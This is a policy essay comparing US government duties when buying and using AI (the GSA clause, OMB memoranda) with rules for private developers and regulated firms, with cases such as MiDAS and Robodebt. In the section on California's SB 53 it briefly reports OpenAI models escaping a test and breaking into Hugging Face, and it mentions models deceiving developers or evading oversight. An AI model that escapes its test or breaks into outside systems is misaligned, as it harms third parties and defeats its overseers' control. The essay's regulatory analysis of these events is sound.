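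GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the contractor must vet its subcontractors, document the vetting, and report a material violation within 72 hours. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, worsens its performance or increases its bias. The government may run automated tests on the model and suspend its use.

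Contractors had criticized many parts of the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the government would own outputs built on a contractor's own material. The Coalition also pointed out that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model and cannot make its developer change its terms or disclose how the model works. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, wanted a phased start and relief for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

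| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's internal use of AI | Exempt if incidental to the purchase | Exempt unless the government receives or accesses the tool, or the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| AI in office software | Exempt if part of a common product, such as a word processor | Covers document and productivity tools in which AI is a material feature |
| Contractor's own material | Protected if it existed before the contract | Also protected if developed independently of the contract |
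| Subcontractors | Duties depended on the firm's role | Duties reach firms that handle government data |
| Political content | No "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

Vendors did well on intellectual property and subcontractors, and badly on office software and suspension. The rules on foreign control exempt models whose weights, code and training data are all public, but not models that are only open-weight. The final clause still overrides a vendor's standard terms, so the Coalition's complaint about integrators still applies. A reseller has seven days to report that a model's safeguards have become weaker, but may not know unless the developer tells it.

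The political wording also divides people who welcomed the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. But GSA can still ask for documentation tied to those principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though it gives them much less room to do so than the earlier drafts did.

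The seller does most of this work, so the clause slows an agency mainly if it drives vendors away or makes them charge more. The clause may even help with review. Zava stresses that it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the buyer's right to run its own tests. The disability agency could run its old appeals through the new model before the old one is withdrawn. Without the clause, it would have to negotiate for that opportunity on its own.

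### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026, agencies already using Anthropic's Claude received an order to stop, which no impact assessment or failed test had prompted. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". He gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

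President Trump then banned Anthropic's products across the government, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and agencies began to stop using Claude (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in March, and the administration let government employees keep using Claude. On 27 August she ruled that the government-wide ban and one of the designations were unlawful. She found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it proper notice, and that Hegseth had not followed established procedure.

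The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the relevant law covers a vendor that can change how its product works, whatever its motives. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the judges thought the department could not be expected to keep using an old one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

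The Defense Department's exclusion of Claude therefore stands for now, but the ban on its use by the rest of the government does not. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's judgment of the supply chain risk, and his defenders could argue that assessing such risk is itself a form of review. But he made that judgment within a week of a failed negotiation over contract terms, and the department gave Anthropic its supporting materials only afterwards. The ban on civilian agencies had even less review behind it, and the procedural duties that critics blame for delay helped Anthropic get it lifted.

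The episode probably also created review work. An agency that replaced Claude with another model had to bring the new model within its authority to operate and redo the testing for any high-impact use. If it went back to Claude after the March ruling, it may have had to repeat some of this work.

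## Do private developers face the same duties, and why might government face more?

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to assess or test a model before its own staff use it, though members of Congress have proposed such laws. State and European laws now fill part of this gap, but they mostly apply when a company releases a model to others, and they leave the company much freer to decide how its own staff use it.

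### What binds a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, is the closest thing to OMB's rules for private developers. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack the model carries out on its own, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far too high to cover a model that wrongly denies a thousand people their pensions.

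The developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so no report is due while the company keeps the model in house. Internal use brings lighter duties. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively itself, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late amendments removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum fine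 from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026. The law required Anthropic to have a framework covering extensive internal use, but Anthropic could decide what the framework contained, and the law did not require the 24-hour review it held. An agency also writes its own assessment, but OMB prescribes the contents.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It did not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State senator Scott Wiener thought the narrower scope was a mistake, according to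 *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California is also using older law. In mid-November its attorney general sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). If the suit succeeds, general law will have been applied to a kind of internal testing that SB 53 missed, although only after the damage.

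Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the Act, so the Act's duties may grow. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three laws, as the White House wants it to do with state AI laws.

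The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, presumed under the Act to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But these duties apply only to models placed on the market. An explanatory recital excludes a company's own model if it is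 used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers training as well as deployment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

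The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so they should apply to tests like the one that went wrong at OpenAI.

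| | Status in December 2026 | Releasing a model | Using it internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Public report on risks and assessments | Framework must cover extensive use; confidential summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with additions | Close to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most capable models, testing and risk reduction | Purely internal processes largely excluded |
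| White House Accord | Voluntary | Controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board committee | The same, including during training |

As written, the Accord demands more independence than OMB does, because an agency's independent reviewer works for that same agency. But a company that ignores the Accord only breaks a promise, while an agency that skips OMB's practices has to stop using the system. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the government's voluntary scheme for vetting models before release, because the White House has no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

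### Lenders, employers and insurers

It is fairer to compare a benefits agency with a bank or insurer that uses a purchased model than with a developer's engineers, and many laws apply to such companies.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must normally notify them within 30 days and either give specific reasons or offer to do so. The Act has no exception for a lender that can't explain its own model. In 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate each one, and monitor the results. OMB's 2024 practices look much like these.

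Federal discrimination law covers private employers with at least 15 workers, whatever tools they hire with. New York City also requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit no more than a year before use, publish a summary and notify candidates. M-25-21 requires neither a separate bias test nor individual notice, so a private employer in Manhattan may have stricter duties on these points than a federal agency, though it may not comply with them. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

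Makers of medical diagnostic software often need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The Office of Personnel Management made nearly the same distinction for federal hiring in 2026. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a physician or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, make any decision to refuse medically necessary care.

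A disability insurer is the closest match to the agency with 10,000 appeals. An insurer that runs an employer's disability plan must usually decide a claim within 45 days, explain any refusal and let the claimant appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. The claimant can then sue. Federal benefits law mainly regulates how the insurer treats the claimant, whatever tools it uses. It does not require the insurer to test its model before launch, write an impact assessment or list the model in a public inventory. The agency has similar duties to its claimants, and OMB also requires work before launch.

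The first of the four steps therefore holds, but "only government" is an exaggeration. The agency's duties are much more detailed than those covering a developer's internal use. The agency also does more before launch than a regulated private user, though the private user often faces greater risk in court afterwards.

A law can impose the same duty on government and some private firms. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies that use high-risk AI, and from private firms that provide public services, score people's credit, or use AI to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that include it.

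### Why a government might owe more

A government can do things to people that a company can't. An unemployment agency can stop a person's income and then take their tax refund to recover an alleged debt, whereas a company that thinks a customer owes it money generally has to sue. If one bank's model misjudges an applicant, they can try another bank, but an unemployed worker in Michigan has only one unemployment agency. That agency doesn't lose customers if its model is bad, and wrongful refusals may save it money for a while, so it lacks the usual commercial pressure to be accurate and may even have a financial incentive not to be.

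Suing a government for damages is also harder than suing a company, because governments are immune from many claims unless they consent. Review before launch can partly replace the fear of damages that keeps a company careful. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) argues that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise, so an agency that relies on a system its officials don't understand weakens its claim to that power.

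These are good reasons, but they support a narrower set of duties than agencies now have. They justify close review of a tool that decides benefits, but not lengthy review of one that drafts meeting notes. People also have no alternative when an agency is slow, so their dependence on it is a reason to avoid delays as well as errors. In the private sector, too, people often have little choice. Employers choose many Americans' health insurance, and Hugging Face could not have avoided OpenAI's test by taking its business elsewhere. If people without a choice deserve protection, developers' internal use should probably face stricter duties as well.

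The Constitution supplies a further reason. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and they do not bind private insurers. The Supreme Court set out the usual test of how much process is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

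1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that extra safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost because the majority thought that disability decisions rested mostly on reliable medical reports, and that a full hearing afterwards, with back pay, was enough. The reversal rates before the Court were hard to interpret. Officials reversed 58.6 per cent of the refusals that claimants took to a hearing but only 3.3 per cent of all decisions, because most people never had a hearing. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home and furniture, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

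Under the test, a safeguard's value depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official takes an hour, costing $50, to check a fraud accusation and catches half of the false ones. If 1 per cent of accusations are false, the agency spends $10,000 for each false accusation it prevents. If 93 per cent are false, it spends about $108. An agency that has not tested its system doesn't know which situation it is in, which is a strong argument for testing first.

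Due process is mostly about notice and a fair chance to reply, so it most strongly supports the individual notice that OMB dropped in 2025 and the appeals it kept "when appropriate". *Mathews* does not require an impact assessment or a public inventory. The Constitution still requires agencies to provide due process when OMB's memorandum doesn't mention it, but a claimant may have to go to court to get it.

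### Three systems that failed

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013, and for almost two years let the software find people guilty of fraud without human review. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the figures differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated the lack of a reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. Some of the differences were false, because the software spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had earned nothing. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12 per cent interest, and took wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

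The agency reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 20,965 (93 per cent) did not involve fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit that claimants had filed seven years earlier.

Of today's minimum practices, testing before launch would almost certainly have caught the fault. A tester who properly investigated twenty of the accusations could have expected to find about nineteen false. Monitoring should have caught the fault within months. Human oversight is less certain to have done so, because the agency also had to reverse many findings that its staff had taken part in. People could appeal throughout, but those who never saw the accusation missed the deadline, so an appeals practice would have helped little without individual notice.

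Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 to 2019 the government looked for welfare overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records and dividing it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden that amount in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits. Officials used to check such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

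The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis, and that the proposal put to ministers left this out.

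Testing would have worked here too, if officials had compared the averaged debts with real payslips. An impact assessment might well have been a formality, because officials already had the most important warning in writing, and a department that withholds legal advice from its ministers could also withhold an independent reviewer's comments. Appeals helped some individuals but didn't stop the scheme. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. Appeals protect other people only if someone is required to pass the results to whoever monitors the system.

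In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents for fraud or demanded ruinous repayments between about 2005 and 2019. An early count found 26,000 such parents, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, partly by whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), did not learn why the model had picked them. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

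Much of the harm came from a rule that people had written and courts had upheld. A parent who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for the whole year. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents without a model selecting them. No practice on OMB's list would have corrected the repayment rule. Testing might even have been falsely reassuring, because a model would have scored well if it accurately predicted which parents officials would punish.

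M-24-10's comparison of error rates between groups would probably have exposed the effect of nationality. Under M-25-21, the best chance of catching it would be the part of the impact assessment on whether the data suit the purpose, provided the assessor looked at each indicator. Human oversight was in place but did little, because an official who doesn't know why a model flagged someone can't easily dispute the result.

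OMB's safeguards might not have applied to Michigan's or Australia's system even in a federal agency, because M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as dividing a salary by 26. Of the three systems, only the Dutch model clearly counts as AI. An agency could therefore spend months reviewing a fairly accurate learning model while a crude formula that sends out thousands of false debt notices gets no AI review. These scandals are good evidence that governments need to test automated decisions, but weaker evidence that the rules should depend on whether the software is AI.

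### What the civil rights groups asked OMB to keep

On 6 March 2025, four weeks before OMB replaced M-24-10, the ACLU (2025) and twelve other groups, including EPIC, asked Vought in a letter to keep the minimum practices, the public inventory and the other transparency rules. They also made a case that a Trump appointee might accept, citing Trump's own 2020 order and arguing that AI that harms people wastes taxpayers' money and risks lawsuits.

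The letter relied on due process specifically to defend the rule that agencies must tell people when AI leads to a decision against them. It also defended testing in real conditions, independent review, opt-outs and the duty not to use AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks. MiDAS suggests that individual notice was the most serious loss among the protections OMB later dropped, because people can't use their other rights against a decision they don't know about.

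EPIC's comments of December 2023 supported much the same safeguards in OMB's draft, including training for staff and consultation with affected groups. But EPIC feared that agencies would avoid these safeguards by defining risky uses narrowly or granting waivers freely. Its example was software that writes notices to benefit claimants. This software does not decide claims, but a late or mistaken notice can make a person miss an appeal, as happened to many people in Michigan. EPIC therefore wanted a basic assessment for every federal use of AI, and a ban, or at least a presumption of non-compliance, for a few uses such as emotion recognition.

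That would add work for low-risk tools, which is what critics of the requirements object to. EPIC proposed limiting the burden by building the AI questions into the privacy impact assessments that agencies already write.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) asked OMB to keep every use on its list of AI uses presumed to affect people's rights. It doubted that officials could recognise such uses without help, citing a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who was at risk from an AI system and why. CDT also wanted agencies to publish their impact assessments and to justify choosing AI over a method without it. M-25-21 keeps part of that comparison in the impact assessment.

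CDT also wanted chief AI officers to manage the risks of AI that federal agencies pay for through grants, which OMB's draft did not cover. CDT's example was public housing authorities that bought cameras with federal safety grants and then used them to discipline and evict tenants. State unemployment agencies also depend on federal grants for their running costs. A rule limited to AI that federal agencies themselves use would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, however strict the rule's safeguards were.

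## How could procedure weaken an agency?

A duty imposed for good reasons can still leave an agency less able to do its job. Bagley makes the general case for this worry in *The Procedure Fetish*, a 2019 article mainly about regulation, such as pollution limits and car safety rules. He uses "proceduralism" to mean all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past before it can finish an action. He accepts that procedures bring benefits and admits there is little good evidence on how most of them balance efficiency against protection. But he argues that lawyers take the benefits for granted and rarely consider the drawbacks.

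### Who gains from delay

Every required step takes staff away from other work. The managers responsible for these steps usually run several projects at once, so even a small step can create a queue. The part of OMB that reviews major regulations had about four dozen staff for between 415 and 831 significant actions a year, or about 17 each in the busiest year. Delay helps opponents of an action by giving them more time to lobby Congress and the White House. Meanwhile, the official who championed the project may leave, or an election may change the agency's priorities. If the agency finishes anyway, a court can still stop it. Bagley cites research in which about one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeded. Agencies know all this, and he thinks they often weaken their rules in advance to avoid a fight.

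Courts rarely order agencies to act, so an agency that does nothing faces much less legal risk than one that acts. Procedure therefore favours people who like things as they are. Bagley thinks these are mostly businesses that want less regulation, and businesses can also afford the lawyers and experts needed to make good use of a right to comment.

Bagley disputes lawyers' usual defense of procedure, which is that it makes agencies legitimate and protects them from capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. He separates legal legitimacy from public trust. Congress has created agencies by law since its first session, and if they were unconstitutional, public comment would not change that. People trust an agency that seems capable, prompt and fair, so a procedure that stops it from doing its job may lose as much trust as it earns. Procedure can also make capture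 worse, because the right to take part is most valuable to those who can pay to use it. Bagley is arguing against his own side, and on a law blog he described the article as "more polemical than most of my work".

Callaci and Vaheesan, in *Rethinking State Capacity*, reply that agencies learn from the public. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed to ban noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival employer, it received 26,000 comments. Thousands of people described how the clauses had affected their careers, and Callaci and Vaheesan think these accounts improved the final rule. But the rule came out five years after the first petition, and a judge blocked it four months later. Consultation informed the agency, and a different procedure, judicial review, kept the rule from ever taking effect. Callaci and Vaheesan mostly agree with Bagley about the courts and OMB's reviewers,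 but disagree with him about public participation.

They also blame a lack of staff, money and political will. They say government builds fast when the will exists, citing a detention centre that Florida put up in the Everglades in days. That example partly weakens their argument, because the governor used emergency powers to avoid the ordinary procedures.

Others doubt that procedure slows agencies much. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted the regulations that federal agencies issued over several decades, found that there were many and they came fairly quickly, and concluded that rulemaking had not "ossified". Stanford RegLab's (2023) letter to OMB cites their estimate of one to two years for most rules, along with a Government Accountability Office average of about four years across 16 case studies of major rules. Both figures can be right, since they cover different kinds of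 rule. Bagley, drawing on the law professor Richard Pierce, also notes that critics worry about rules with large economic effects, while the Yackees mostly counted everyday ones. His further reply, that an increasingly complex world should have produced more rules anyway, is much less convincing because it could explain away almost any count. The evidence fits a modest version of the theory, in which procedure seriously slows large, contested actions but has little effect on routine ones.

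Only part of this applies to an agency's own use of AI. M-25-21 gives the public no enforceable rights, so a court is unlikely to stop a project for violating it, and few lobbyists will fight a tool that searches case files. But projects still have to wait for managers' attention. The process also still favors inaction, because an official has to sign off on the risk of using a model, while no one is accountable for claims that remain delayed because no one proposed using a model.

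### Why governments tie their own hands

Caputo has more sympathy than Bagley for the people who ask for procedure. Government needs experts to deal with complicated technology. Judges, legislators and the public can't easily check what those experts do, so they ask for things they can check, such as a written record, reasons and disclosures. Each request is sensible, but together they slow the agency and eventually make its work harder to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". His example is the national limit on fine particles in the air. To change that one number, the government took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Some of that work was surely worth doing, because the limit applies to the air that the whole country breathes.

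Bagley thinks the distrust behind administrative law is largely based on a myth, whereas Caputo thinks overseers have a real problem. If Caputo is right, cutting procedure without giving overseers another way to check would soon lead to new demands for procedure. Such demands seem likely with AI, because a judge can ask an official to explain a decision but cannot get a reliable explanation from most models.

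Constraints can also make a government stronger. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) retells a well-known argument about England by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. The Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the money and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders now expected to be repaid, so the Crown could borrow far more, at lower interest, and pay for a war with France.

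Mechanick also gives a modern example. The terms of federal grants to build chip factories let officials administer the awards at "the discretion of the government", which made some applicants very uneasy. They wanted courts to hold the government to the reasonableness standard usual in commercial contracts, but officials concluded that they had no authority to promise this.

*The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026) adds that the government loosened the constraints on its agencies during the Second World War and that a series of blunders followed, including a ban on selling sliced bread. This is weaker evidence, because an agency that rationed more than 90 per cent of consumer goods would have made foolish rules under almost any procedure.

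The English example suggests that a duty to test AI could help an agency if it made claimants, or other agencies with useful data, more willing to cooperate. But the Crown benefited because lenders believed it could not break its promises. A president can withdraw M-25-21 at any time and claimants can't enforce it, so it is a fairly weak commitment.

### How a suggestion becomes a requirement

In *Culture eats policy*, Pahlka (2023) looks at what happens to a rule after it is written. Her main example is the software that Raytheon was writing for a new generation of GPS satellites. The project was late and over budget, and Matthew Weaver of the US Digital Service went to help. The industry has a simple standard protocol for sending data from satellites to ground stations, but Raytheon's software took each message out of that protocol, recoded it, passed it through a complicated program called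 an enterprise service bus, and then reversed the steps to return it to the original protocol. As a result, the data arrived too late for the ground stations to do their calculations.

The engineers knew that the bus was a terrible idea, but their contract required it. Pahlka traces the requirement back through four stages:

1. In the 1990s, Congress told each agency to have an "architecture" for its information technology. The law did not mention a bus.
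2. A council of chief information officers released a 434-page architecture for the whole government in 1999. It mentions the bus five times, always in charts or diagrams of components that might be useful.
3. The Defense Department's architecture turned the suggestion into a requirement, and the Air Force's architecture repeated it.
4. Contracting officers wrote the requirement into Raytheon's contract.

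Everyone in this chain was trying to comply as fully as possible. Pahlka attributes their caution to the two ways officials are held accountable. Congress judges them on results. It held ten hearings in one month on the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, but it cannot fire a career official. Auditors and inspectors general check whether officials followed the process, and an official who breaches it can be denied a promotion or lose their job. Dropping the bus would have required dozens of people to accept a risk that most of them did not understand, and any one of them could refuse. If twelve officials must agree to a change, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the change has only a 28 per cent chance of approval.

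Pahlka (2024) expected each department and office to turn President Biden's order on AI into its own, stricter instructions. She already had one example, in which an official in charge of a health data programme told researchers that certain programmes supplying data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. Someone eventually corrected the mistake. She sees the same habit in computer security, where the law lets teams choose from about 300 controls but their superiors routinely insist on all of them.

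These are anecdotes, and the GPS case comes from a project in enough trouble to need outside help, so they can't show how common the problem is. But some of the record fits Pahlka's account. In August 2026 the personnel office complained that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which is almost exactly what she predicted. The software team 18F also made its security approvals much faster without any change in the law. If Pahlka is right that skilled staff matter far more than the wording of the rules, critics who mainly want a shorter memorandum from OMB may be disappointed, because a cautious office will read the shorter text just as strictly.

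### What RegLab asked OMB to change

Besides Pahlka, the signers of the RegLab letter of 30 November 2023 included a former justice of California's Supreme Court and a former senior manager of Social Security appeals. They praised much of OMB's draft and objected mainly to its breadth. The draft defined AI as "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a basis" for a decision that significantly affected access to government benefits, among other things. It also presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it would "meaningfully influence" decisions about "government benefits or services", a phrase the draft did not define. Stanford RegLab pointed out that this could cover campsite permits and the price a postal clerk charges for a parcel, as well as more than 200,000 applications for unemployment insurance a week.

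The uses of AI within one programme also differ. The Social Security Administration might use it to digitise documents, search a file, decide the order of cases or catch errors in draft decisions, while a person still decides every appeal. The letter argues that treating all of these as equally risky makes little sense. Digitising documents is surely low-risk, but the letter may understate the risk of using AI to order cases, which can make a claimant wait months longer.

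The Postal Service began using machines to read addresses in 1965. Read literally, the draft might have required it to let people opt out of having a machine read the digits on their envelopes. Stanford RegLab called this an extreme example, but an official of the kind Pahlka describes might well have taken it seriously.

The letter's other example of digit recognition is the Internal Revenue Service, where staff still typed in figures from paper tax returns by hand decades after computers had learned to read digits. The agency had a backlog of 10.2 million unprocessed returns. The letter dates this to 2023, though the article it cites is from 2022. Either way, the backlog is older than OMB's draft, so the AI safeguards cannot have caused it. The example shows how much work can pile up when an agency doesn't use a simple tool, and that an agency can fail to adopt one even without an AI review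 to stop it.

Benefits agencies already hear appeals, and Stanford RegLab saw no reason to build a second system for decisions that involved AI. It cited research showing that individual appeals are bad at correcting faults that affect everyone, which fits what happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. It proposed instead comparing decisions made with AI against a representative set made without it. That would be a better way to find a general fault, but it would not help a person who needs this month's payment.

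The draft told agencies to consult "affected groups" and to consider not using the AI if the feedback was negative. The letter warned that one hostile comment might then stop a good project, and included a joke that the tax service would have to consult tax cheats. Honest people whom a model wrongly selects for an audit are affected too, and the group knew this, since one signatory had worked on a study of racial disparities in tax audits. Pahlka later predicted that consultation on AI would take four years or more, but she based this on the average for major rules. That average would apply only if agencies consulted through formal rulemaking, which the draft did not require.

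OMB answered such worries by saying that chief AI officers could grant exemptions. Stanford RegLab doubted that many would. An officer has reason to refuse, because investigators will find the signed exemption if the system later fails, but the officer will rarely have to explain why a useful tool never appeared. The letter reuses the GPS software example, so it adds no independent evidence for Pahlka's account.

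OMB met several of the requests in the final memoranda:

| RegLab's request | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI only if it is "the principal basis" for a decision | Changed to "a principal basis" | Kept, and applied to the list of presumed uses as well |
| Limit the benefits category to significant programmes | Limited to critical services | The same |
| Let existing appeals serve for AI | Allowed | Allowed |
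| No opt-out from tools deep inside a process | Opt-out kept where practicable, with exceptions | Opt-out dropped, except "when possible" in pilots |
| Narrow the duty to consult, and soften the wording on negative feedback | Duty kept for AI that affects rights; negative feedback does not automatically end a project | A way to comment, where appropriate |
| Compare bias with the existing process | Test for significant differences and reduce harmful ones | Separate bias test dropped |
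| Make notices feasible | Notice of adverse decisions kept | Individual notice dropped, except as part of the choice in pilots |

OMB received many other comments, so the match does not prove that the letter caused the changes. The choice of "a" over "the" also matters because a decision can have more than one principal basis. In 2025 OMB went well beyond what RegLab had asked for. The letter called notice and explanation "linchpins of due process" and supported tests for bias, so its criticism of the draft is not an endorsement of M-25-21.

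### Delay, staff time, caution and deterrence

These writers tend to treat several costs as one, though the costs have different remedies. One is delay, the time between proposing a project and first using it, which an agency can often shorten by doing its reviews at the same time. Delay can become permanent if two rules conflict. When the Biden administration told agencies to assess whether they served different groups fairly, 21 of the 25 that filed plans reported serious problems with data, according to Stanford RegLab. Pahlka blames this largely on privacy and paperwork laws, which restrict agencies from collecting the data they need for such an assessment.

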